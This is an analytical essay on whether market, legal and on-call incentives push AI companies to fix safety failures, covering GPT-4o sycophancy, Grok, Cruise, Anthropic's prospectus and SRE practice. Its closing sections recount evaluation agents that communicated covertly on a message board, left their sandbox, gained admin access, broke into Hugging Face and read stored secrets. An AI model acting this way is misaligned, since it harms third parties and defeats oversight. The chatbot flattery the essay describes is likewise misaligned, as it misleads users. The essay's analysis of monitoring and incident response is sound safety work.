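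The most important lasting change was a new rule about launches. Before the rollback, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Afterwards, it promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and said it would announce small updates and their known limitations.

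Under this rule, a tester's unease can now outweigh a good score, which directly addresses the mistake OpenAI made in April. Someone at OpenAI still has to decide how much unease is enough, and that person may also have a target for user growth.

Later reporting suggests that such targets mattered. In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times reported that the April update had done well in testing partly because its users were more likely to come back every day. They also described an internal memo from October in which the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", wrote that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A user metric was again a company priority six months after OpenAI had promised to be more sceptical of such metrics. This doesn't prove that anybody broke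 the new rule, since a company can pursue growth and still block a flattering model.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the old model's warmth. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. Some customers wanted back a model that critics considered too agreeable, so their demand didn't punish carelessness the way customer demand is supposed to.

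The rollback also couldn't fix an older problem. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* discusses a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and points out that this was happening before the April update made it worse. By July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) was comparing OpenAI's statements about sycophancy with its actions, for an audience that included policymakers and enforcers.

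### Two failures of Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that also posts replies on his social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts, apologised and blamed a change to the code around the model. The change had been live for 16 hours. Old instructions in that code told Grok not to worry about offending people and made it copy the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI removed the instructions and said it had restructured the system to prevent more abuse.

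Grok's posts did little commercial damage to xAI. Within a week, the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts for three of its rivals. Wired reported that another federal agency had dropped a planned deal because of the posts, but in September that agency agreed to offer Grok across the government for 42 cents per organisation.

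The second failure was worse and took longer to fix. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in revealing clothes or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. It did not announce a block on editing real people into revealing clothes until 14 January, more than two weeks after the images began to spread.

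By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation. California and the European Commission opened their own later that month. The threat of losing whole countries probably influenced xAI more than the loss of individual users did, since its first restriction left the feature available to anyone who paid.

The difference in speed was probably partly technical, since deleting a few lines of instructions is easier than teaching an image model what to refuse. The failures also had different commercial effects. Hardly any business wants a chatbot that praises Hitler, but the image feature was popular with its users, and most of its victims were not the people making the requests.

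xAI still attracted investors during the scandal, announcing a $20 billion funding round on 6 January. It merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX the following month. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June, the largest stock market debut in history at the time, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). But SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so its listing is poor evidence of what investors thought about Grok.

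### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

A lawsuit can make a company take notice of a harm that hardly affects its sales. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots. The company announced new safety features the same day, including a message that directs users to a crisis line, and later built a separate model for teenagers.

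In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, but few companies willingly give up even that many. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They didn't disclose the terms.

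The age limit came 13 months after the first lawsuit. In the meantime, more families sued, a federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and California passed a law about them. The first lawsuit started this process, but it's impossible to say how much it would have achieved alone.

OpenAI acted sooner. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued the company. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o to get ahead of Google. OpenAI denies that it was responsible. On the day of the lawsuit it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it launched parental controls about five weeks later. (Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so that update can't have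 contributed.)

These changes met commercial resistance almost immediately. In October, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful or enjoyable for many people. He said the company now had better tools and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He may have been right, because a chatbot that treats every sad user as an emergency is not very helpful. But the episode suggests that commercial and legal incentives work on different timescales, since a product manager can see within days how a restriction affects usage, while a court may take years to decide what damages a company owes for not having one.

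### Cruise and Waymo

The most expensive incident began on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then began pulling over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that Cruise's cars weren't safe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Much of the dispute was about what Cruise had told regulators. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to show officials the full video, but a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings. The staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it.

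Cruise stopped operating all its driverless cars across the United States and recalled 950 of them to change how they behaved after a crash. Its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. Over the next year it agreed to pay federal and state penalties totaling a little over $2 million. The penalties were trivial for General Motors, but losing its permits left Cruise with no driverless service to sell. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

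Only part of that $10 billion was a cost of the crash. General Motors had spent most of it before then, and said it ended the robotaxi program because of the time and money it would still need in an increasingly competitive market. California had also made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet in August 2023, before the crash, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. Still, Cruise was expanding to new cities before the crash, and afterward it never again carried paying passengers without a driver.

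Waymo, its main competitor, kept operating. In December 2023, two of its cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other in Phoenix. Nobody was hurt. Waymo reported the collisions to the authorities, corrected the software within weeks and recalled the old version. By August 2024 it was providing 100,000 paid rides a week.

The two incidents show that regulators and passengers could tell one robotaxi company from another. Cruise's customers could also switch to a competitor, which is roughly what has to be true for a careful company to gain from a rival's failure. But the incidents weren't equally serious, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of honesty. A year and a half later, sycophancy hurt OpenAI far less, because no official had the power to take ChatGPT off the market over it.

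The car's mistake was also much easier to see. A crash has a time, a place, a victim and usually a video. If a chatbot gives someone bad advice over several months, their family may find out only by reading the conversations afterwards.

### What share prices can detect

Economists often use event studies to estimate what bad news costs a company. They compare the return on its shares around the date of the news with the return they would normally expect, given how the whole market moved:

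abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly the share normally responds to the market. The economists estimate both from earlier months.

In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's new chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer about which telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. This was a factual error rather than a safety failure. On the day it made news, shares in Google's parent Alphabet fell about 7.7%, losing roughly $100 billion in market value, while the S&P 500 fell about 1.1%. If β was 1.1 and α was close to zero, the abnormal return (the part not explained by the market's movement) was about −6.5%.

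The error alone can hardly have been worth $100 billion. Microsoft had demonstrated a chatbot for its search engine the day before, and investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind. If so, they were punishing Google for looking slow or incompetent, and a manager who took that seriously might have hurried the next release. Google opened Bard to the public about six weeks later.

There is better evidence on data breaches, which resemble some AI safety incidents. In a 2004 study of internet security breaches, Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan found that affected companies lost an average of about 2.1% of their market value within two days. Averaging across many breaches helps separate their effect from the other reasons a company's share price moves.

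Suppose a company is worth $1.3 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth at the end of its first day on the stock market, and that its abnormal return typically varies by 2% a day. The table shows how large the average fall would have to be to stand out from this noise at the usual 5% significance level.

| Number of similar incidents | Smallest average fall that stands out | Value of that fall |
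|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | $51 billion |
| 25 | 0.8% | $10 billion |
| 100 | 0.4% | $5 billion |

An event study of a company worth $1.3 trillion would not detect an incident that cost it $5 billion. The same is true of a legal settlement as large as the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay authors, which is about 0.1% of $1.3 trillion. An incident with no detected effect may still have cost enough to pay for years of safety work.

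Newly listed shares can fluctuate much more than this. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026 and closed at $97.17, a 13% fall unrelated to any incident.

Event studies also need a share price, and the two companies with some of the best-documented incidents didn't have one. Nobody could measure how their own shares responded to the sycophantic update, or to the break-ins at other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, because OpenAI is still private and Anthropic was private until that November. Researchers can now study how Anthropic's shares respond to its own incidents and to OpenAI's. If the shares fall after an OpenAI incident, investors expect the damage to spread, and if they rise, investors expect customers to switch.

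Even a precise estimate would cover only what shareholders lose, not the external cost.

### OpenAI's growth after July 2026

OpenAI's sales grew quickly after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which might suggest that customers didn't care, but the first reports exaggerated the growth. OpenAI's annualised revenue, usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, was just over $40 billion in August. In late September, several outlets reported that it was approaching $70 billion. On 8 October it emerged that OpenAI had told investors the September figure was almost $50 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026).

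The confusion arose when investors tried to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI doesn't. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, citing the Financial Times, says investors had adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards to match, which produced the $40 billion estimate for August. When OpenAI later told them that revenue had grown by 70%, they applied this to the $40 billion and got nearly $70 billion, as Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains. August's $40 billion and September's $50 billion measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give OpenAI's growth.

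Quarterly revenue is a safer starting point. OpenAI reported $6.7 billion for April to June, an annual rate of about $27 billion. If the September figure uses the same accounting, that rate had almost doubled by the end of the summer. So revenue did grow, but much less than reported in the headlines.

However, the incident may have cost OpenAI sales despite this rapid growth. Measuring the loss would require knowing how much OpenAI would have sold without the incident. If annualised revenue would otherwise have reached $55 billion, the incident was costing OpenAI $5 billion a year.

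OpenAI also released a much better model, GPT-6 Astra, in the same period. It told investors that growth accelerated after the launch and that lower prices for its cheaper models increased usage, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. A company might dislike what happened to Hugging Face and still buy Astra because it writes better code. Other customers may be waiting for their contracts to end.

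It would be equally careless to infer from Anthropic's slower growth that safety incidents cost it revenue. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, to $11.5 billion, then grew 46% in the third, to $16.8 billion. The slowdown followed Anthropic's disclosure in July that Claude models had broken into real systems, but the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames unpopular models, a problem with data retention and strong competition from Astra.

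Some of OpenAI's costs don't show up in its revenue yet. It cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet its safety standards. The company had projected that its annualised revenue would rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of 2026, or by about $6.7 billion a month. If the cancellation put OpenAI one month behind that schedule, its revenue would still grow, but it would lose about $560 million in sales every month until it caught up.

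OpenAI has also postponed its stock market listing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026) reported that the company no longer expected to list in 2026 because it was working on safety concerns. Altman said in September that it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". A listing would have raised money and let employees sell shares, so the delay could matter to an engineer who had been counting on selling. Altman's explanation is plausible, but safety is also a more flattering reason than weak finances, and the revenue correction came only weeks later.

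The price of OpenAI's shares in private deals is weak evidence of what safety incidents cost. In September, OpenAI was discussing a funding round that would value it at about $1.4 trillion, and by November it was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money. But technology shares in general fell by more than a tenth between early October and Anthropic's listing, which could explain the whole difference.

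### What Anthropic told its investors

A company must publish a prospectus describing its risks before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX had used 38 pages for its risks. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list includes Dario Amodei's reputation.

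CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, who notes that companies commonly disclose a long list of risks. Shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger that the company warned them about, so the length of Anthropic's list isn't good evidence of how much it expects to lose. The details are more useful because they describe how an incident would cause a financial loss.

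Anthropic told investors in a filing that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand, business and results. According to the filing, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, the company might discover a dangerous ability only after releasing a model, and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". OpenAI avoided most of this expense in April 2025 because it could go back to an older version. Going back would be harder for Anthropic if customers had already built products on the new model, or if the old one had the same flaw.

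It could also lose a few very large customers. Two of them, which The New Republic says are widely thought to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of its revenue, roughly $3.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Unlike someone with a $20 subscription, who can only cancel, a customer of that size can ask detailed questions about safety and expect answers.

Ordinary users also matter to Anthropic, because people who like Claude at home often persuade their employers to buy it. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the effects of regular AI use on mental health aren't yet fully understood, and that the risks to children may be especially serious. If its chatbot harmed a child, Anthropic could lose a lawsuit, and it could also lose the parent's employer as a customer.

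Anthropic warned that no single insurer could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole industry might not be able to either. This is consistent with Trout's estimate that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance. Anthropic and its shareholders would bear any losses above the limit, or the victims would if the company couldn't pay.

Anthropic told investors that a serious failure of any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to "sweeping regulatory responses". This shared risk gives a careful company a reason to want strict rules for its rivals. It also weakens that company's own reason to take care, because the company could spend heavily on safety and still lose customers over someone else's mistake. Robotaxi companies didn't share a reputation to that extent, since Waymo kept growing after Cruise collapsed.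 AI companies may be different if customers can't tell which models are safe.

Anthropic's spending commitments make any loss of customers more dangerous. It has agreed to buy $475 billion of computing power over the next decade, according to The New Republic, and can't cancel most of it. Customers mostly pay for what they use. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year. If an incident reduced usage by 10%, Anthropic would lose about $6.7 billion in revenue a year, but its computing bill would stay the same. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors about this mismatch between its revenue and its fixed costs.

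The same commitments also push Anthropic to keep releasing models. In a draft of its prospectus, the company said that new models drive customers' usage and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). A delay would certainly leave Anthropic paying for chips that earn less than they could, and a product manager would have to explain it this quarter. An incident might have the same effect, but that is less certain.

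Anthropic told investors that it believes the market will reward reliable and trustworthy AI, but that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. Wang and Soni report that the draft prospectus left out how much Anthropic spends on safety research, though the company had separately disclosed that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. thezvi thinks the final prospectus plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would be willing to sacrifice for safety, because the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. He may well be right, since a prospectus is meant to attract investors as well as warn them.

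Despite the warnings, Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had hoped for, and they ended the first day 17% higher. Investors may have thought that a catastrophe was very unlikely, that they could sell before one happened, or that in the worst case it wouldn't matter which shares they owned. The price might have been even higher without the risks, but there is no way to tell from one listing.

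Shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to change its priorities. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But the founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, so an incident that cut the share price by 1% would cost them about $1.5 billion.

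Employees now have a visible stake in avoiding incidents too. An engineer with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if a bad release lowered the share price by 5%. But she would lose the same amount if a team she had never met caused the incident, and she would gain $100,000 if a successful launch raised the price by 5%.

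## Whether on-call duty makes engineers act on safety problems

On-call duty gives an engineer a much more personal reason to prevent an incident than owning company shares does. If she releases something fragile while she is on call, it may wake her at 3 a.m.

### From the alert to the postmortem

Suppose an AI assistant that manages address books starts showing some users other people's private contacts. Monitoring software detects that requests are reaching the wrong accounts and sends an alert, called a page, to the on-call engineer's phone.

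How quickly an on-call engineer must respond depends on the product. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical limits of 5 minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. According to Great Circle's *How often should your engineers be on call* (2018), an engineer with a 30-minute limit can go out to dinner if she brings a laptop, but with a 5-minute limit she can hardly leave home except for a brief errand such as moving her laundry.

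An on-call engineer first acknowledges the page, so that everyone knows somebody is dealing with it. *Being On-Call*, a guide from PagerDuty, which sells paging software, recommends passing the alert to the next person if nobody acknowledges it within five minutes.

Then she judges how severe the problem is. Companies usually have a scale, with something like a misspelt button label at the bottom and a leak of private data near the top. If the severity is high, she should escalate, which may involve waking a database specialist, a manager and perhaps a lawyer.

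The on-call engineer contains a problem before she repairs it. Even if she doesn't know why the assistant is mixing up its users, she can switch the feature off or restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and look for the cause in the morning.

After an incident, the team writes a postmortem. Google keeps its postmortems free of blame so that engineers will expose faults rather than play them down. According to the *Google SRE Book*, Google wants a postmortem for every significant incident and considers incidents that paged nobody even more useful to study, because they probably reveal a gap in the monitoring.

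### Why it matters who carries the pager

Suppose six engineers take turns on call, a week at a time. A flaw in their product triggers two alerts a week, and whoever is on duty spends two hours dealing with each. The team spends 208 hours a year on these alerts, or about 35 hours per engineer. If one of them can repair the flaw in 20 hours, she will save herself time within a year.

If another team answered the pages, an engineer who spent 20 hours on a repair would save none of her own time. Even if her six-person team took turns answering them, she wouldn't do a 50-hour repair purely to save her own time, although it would save the team 208 hours a year. The team would have to share the work, or their manager would have to give her credit for it.

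Google uses this incentive deliberately. Its site reliability engineers (SREs) keep services running and often answer the alerts for products that other people build. Google limits this kind of work to half of their time. If a product creates more, Google sends the excess back to the developers, who may have to join the on-call rota until the load falls. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* describes this as a feedback mechanism that guides developers towards systems that don't need manual intervention. In extreme cases the SREs can "give back the pager", according to *25% on-call rule, paging, actionable alerts* (2019), a blogger's notes on Google's book. The developers then answer every alert until the product meets the SREs' standards.

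These descriptions of Google's practice don't measure how much it changes what developers do. But the reasoning seems sound, because an engineer will certainly notice a week of unbroken sleep, even though managers rarely notice successful prevention.

An on-call engineer can get more sleep by repairing the product or by making the alarm less sensitive, which is usually quicker. A company that only counts pages would see the same improvement either way. This is a good reason to hold postmortems for incidents that paged nobody.

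### Why an error budget suits outages

Google also links reliability to launches, which product teams care about more. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, the company largely judges developers on how quickly they ship and site reliability engineers (SREs) on how reliable the service is. Developers therefore want to release often, SREs want fewer changes, and the pace of releases can depend on who negotiates better.

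An error budget gives them a number to work with instead. The two teams agree on a target, for example that the service should work 99.9% of the time. The other 0.1% is the budget. Over 30 days it comes to

30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

of failure. Developers can spend these minutes on risky releases, but releases stop if they run out. Ilmo, in *My notes on the SRE book*, gives the example of a freeze for the rest of the quarter.

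Suppose a bad release on the 4th of the month takes the service down for 30 minutes. The product manager has 13.2 minutes of allowed downtime left for the next 26 days. If her promotion depends on launches, she has a strong reason to test the next release properly, because another long outage would stop further launches.

In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives (Google)*, a Google speaker explains that 100% reliability is the wrong target for nearly everything, because each improvement takes far more effort than the last and benefits users less. Google even treats its reliability target as a maximum, because a team whose service is much more reliable than it needs to be could have put some of that effort into new features.

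An error budget works for outages because one failed minute is usually much like another and the service recovers afterwards, but severe harm is different. If an agent carries out a million tasks and the target is 99.9%, the budget allows 1,000 failures. Ten runs in which the agent broke into somebody's computer would use up only 1% of the budget, and the team could keep releasing. An error budget also encourages a team with few failures to take more risks, which would be absurd when the failures are people getting hurt.

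Google chose to measure downtime partly because other damage, such as lost trust, is hard to measure. But it recognises that some failures need different treatment. If a contacts app sometimes fails to load profile pictures, engineers should fix it quickly. If it shows one user's private contacts to another, Google thinks it would be appropriate to take the whole service down during the investigation. With a 99.9% availability target, a two-hour shutdown would use up nearly three months' downtime budget, so a company that applied the budget mechanically would punish the team for doing the right thing.

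An error budget could still work for an AI product's frequent, minor mistakes, such as a shop's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. For severe harm, the on-call engineer needs a rule for responding to a single incident.

### Harmful answers that page nobody

On-call systems mostly detect software errors, and a harmful answer from a model often doesn't trigger one. A web server returns the code 200, meaning OK, when it handles a request normally. LeadDev's *Your incident response wasn’t built for AI* (2026), an article for engineering managers, explains that the server returns the same code when a model gives a fluent but wrong answer. A chatbot could therefore repeatedly recommend a dangerous dose of medicine without the system paging an engineer.

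The problem may also be too small to notice in the overall figures. An ordinary bad release affects everyone and shows up within minutes. But if a model starts failing on 3% of requests, all from one group of customers, its average quality may change by less than it normally varies. The company may first hear about it from the staff who look after those customers.

Engineers may be unable to reproduce a bad answer that somebody reports. The same question can get a different answer even with the model's randomness turned all the way down, because the servers process many requests together, which can slightly alter the arithmetic. Occasionally the difference changes one word, and then the rest of the answer.

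LeadDev also argues that companies split the responsibility badly. The product team chooses the model, but the platform team that runs the shared infrastructure is on call. The engineer who gets woken up can't change the model, and the product manager who chose it isn't paged, which removes the personal incentive that Google tries to create. If the company bought the model from somebody else, even the product team can't retrain it.

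LeadDev recommends that the on-call engineer be able to switch off an AI feature without releasing new code or waking a colleague. A company shouldn't launch the feature until it has tested this. The engineer would then have the authority to contain a harmful feature, though she would still need to find out about the harm. A company could also put the product manager on the rota. PagerDuty already recommends this for team managers because it shows them what has been going wrong.

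### When nearly every alert is false

Another AI system can monitor the agents for harm that causes no error. But when dangerous behaviour is rare, most alarms will be false even if the monitor is very accurate.

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs, 10 of which are dangerous. A monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags about one harmless run in a thousand.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
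|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

The share of alerts that are real is

9 / 1,009 = 0.9%

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real, so an engineer could dismiss every one without looking and be right more than 99% of the time. If she investigates 100 of them, there is about a 40% chance that none will be real. Anthropic's reviewers, who sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms, may have had a similar experience.

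The monitor also produces too many alerts. According to Ilmo, Google thinks an SRE should deal with at most two events per shift on average. If the million runs take place over a week with three shifts a day, the rota can handle 42 alerts, and the monitor in the example would produce 24 times as many, or 144 a day. In Google's *On-Call*, one team describes getting fewer than that, about a hundred pages in a typical 24-hour shift, and says it ignored many of them and missed real problems as a result.

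Investigating every alert could still be worthwhile for the company. If each one takes half an hour and an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, the week's alerts cost about $50,000 to investigate, or $5,600 for each dangerous run found. That is very cheap if a dangerous run could lead to a lawsuit. But the engineers would spend around 500 hours on it, and nearly all of that time would seem wasted to them.

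A second check can make the work bearable. Suppose a slower, more thorough system examines the 1,009 flagged runs. It clears 99% of the false alarms but also clears one of the nine dangerous runs. That leaves 18 alerts, 8 of them real, so an engineer has good reason to take each one seriously. However, the company now misses two dangerous runs instead of one.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, in which detectors that need little computing power continuously inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that need more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

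Eighteen alerts a week across 21 shifts average slightly less than one per shift, and many shifts would have none. According to Ilmo's notes, an SRE who consistently gets fewer than one event per shift is wasting time on duty. A company that wants someone ready for a rare disaster has to pay for many quiet shifts.

### The alert of 27 June and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's staff received several warnings before their agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access.

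In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and found that agents were accessing the internet without permission. This happened during training, before the ExploitGym runs that led to the break-in.

On Saturday 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research systems. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board and reaching other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

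A week later, the agents crashed a shared software service by generating too much activity. This got a much stronger response. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. The responders opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI paused some evaluations while it rebuilt the service, then approved a restart on 7 July.

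The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't notice.

The best outside account of those days is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. It estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many, including the agents coordinating the others, stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. That process can't have been a response to the break-in if OpenAI only learned of its agents' involvement a week later. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

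Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July OpenAI found credentials that matched ones taken from Hugging Face, realised that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. It informed the public a day later.

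OpenAI therefore took about eight days to detect the break-in, and it was the victim who stopped the last of the attackers.

### Motive, information or authority

A stronger incentive would be the remedy if the on-call staff failed because they didn't care, but it would achieve little if they didn't know enough or couldn't act.

On 27 June the responders investigated the alert and correctly identified its source. OpenAI doesn't explain why they thought the run could continue, and there is no direct evidence of a bad motive. Stopping the run would have delayed research, and the responders may have seen an unusual test result as something to study rather than an emergency. They may also have believed that activity inside a test environment couldn't hurt anyone.

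The incident also gave product teams little reason to act. OpenAI says it had no effect on customer data or on how its products worked, so no customer would have complained and no product engineer would have been paged. The people on duty, whom OpenAI calls response staff, were probably security specialists rather than the researchers who ran ExploitGym. If so, the people who wanted the test results weren't the ones answering alerts about the test.

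Poor information explains more of the failure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to the incident on 5 July didn't know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Yet one team had seen agents using it in May, and on-call staff had traced an alert to it on 27 June. OpenAI also had systems that read the models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations.

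The responders of 27 June already knew the most important fact, that agents meant to be isolated were communicating and moving through the network. They had no rule for judging how serious this was. The outage a week later was easier to recognise because everyone knew that a crashed service was a problem, and fixing it led responders to the evidence of administrator access.

It is harder to judge whether the staff had the authority to stop the run themselves. They "advised" that stopping wasn't required, which suggests that someone else may have made the final decision. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, so these responsibilities were probably unclear in June. It is also building tools that let responders halt evaluations quickly. They started stopping runs on 19 July but didn't fully block new ones until the next day.

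Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in by itself, because OpenAI did not launch the agents that attacked Hugging Face until after the restart on 7 July. The decision to restart may have mattered more. OpenAI restarted the run after fixing the known security flaws but before its leaders understood what the agents had been doing together.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Axios relied on OpenAI's own report, in which the company acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Nobody has published an independent judgement of the on-call decision. The review by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, and they saw only one agent's record from before 6 July. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use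 of its models.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions they should answer, including which safeguards were active, whether training had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Investigators studying on-call practice would also need to ask responders what they thought would happen to them if they stopped a run unnecessarily.

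### How OpenAI changed its alerts

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying finding. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

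On 27 June, the run continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run with a serious alert stops unless the on-call staff can show that it is safe to continue.

Suppose pausing a run costs $50,000 in lost computing time and would save $20 million if the alert is real. On average, the company gains from pausing if the alert has more than a 0.25% chance of being real. But an engineer who pauses a run for nothing has to explain a visible $50,000 loss to the researchers who were waiting for the results. If she lets it continue, at least 99 times out of 100 nobody will ask her about it. A rule requiring her to pause protects her from the researchers' annoyance, so she doesn't need unusual courage to do it.

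Paging the research team also restores some of the incentive that Google creates by putting developers on call. A researcher whose test keeps waking her has a reason to design the next one more carefully. She also has a reason to dismiss an alert as false to keep her run going, so it helps that the safety and security teams receive the same alert.

The rule depends on what "conclusively" means in practice. A tired engineer who has seen 50 false alarms may decide within five minutes that the next one is false too. OpenAI could check for this by recording how often responders dismiss alerts and having someone else re-examine a sample. LeadDev suggests measuring how many bad outputs human reviewers catch, because a reviewer who approves more than about 95% of outputs is probably just confirming what the system did.

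The response may also be too slow, since the alert and the decision could take an hour in total. On 11 July, the agents posted Hugging Face's live credentials on their message board 26 minutes after they first got data out of its systems. An hour would have been too slow if the first alert had come when they first got data out. However, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, so it was testing the system on an incident it already understood.

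OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page. It eventually wants the most severe alerts to shut down the activity without waiting for a person. An engineer's motives would then matter less when she is on call and more when she helps decide how sensitive the automatic shutdown should be.

### What other developers disclose

AI developers have published very little about who is on call for safety. Most of what is known comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of companies.

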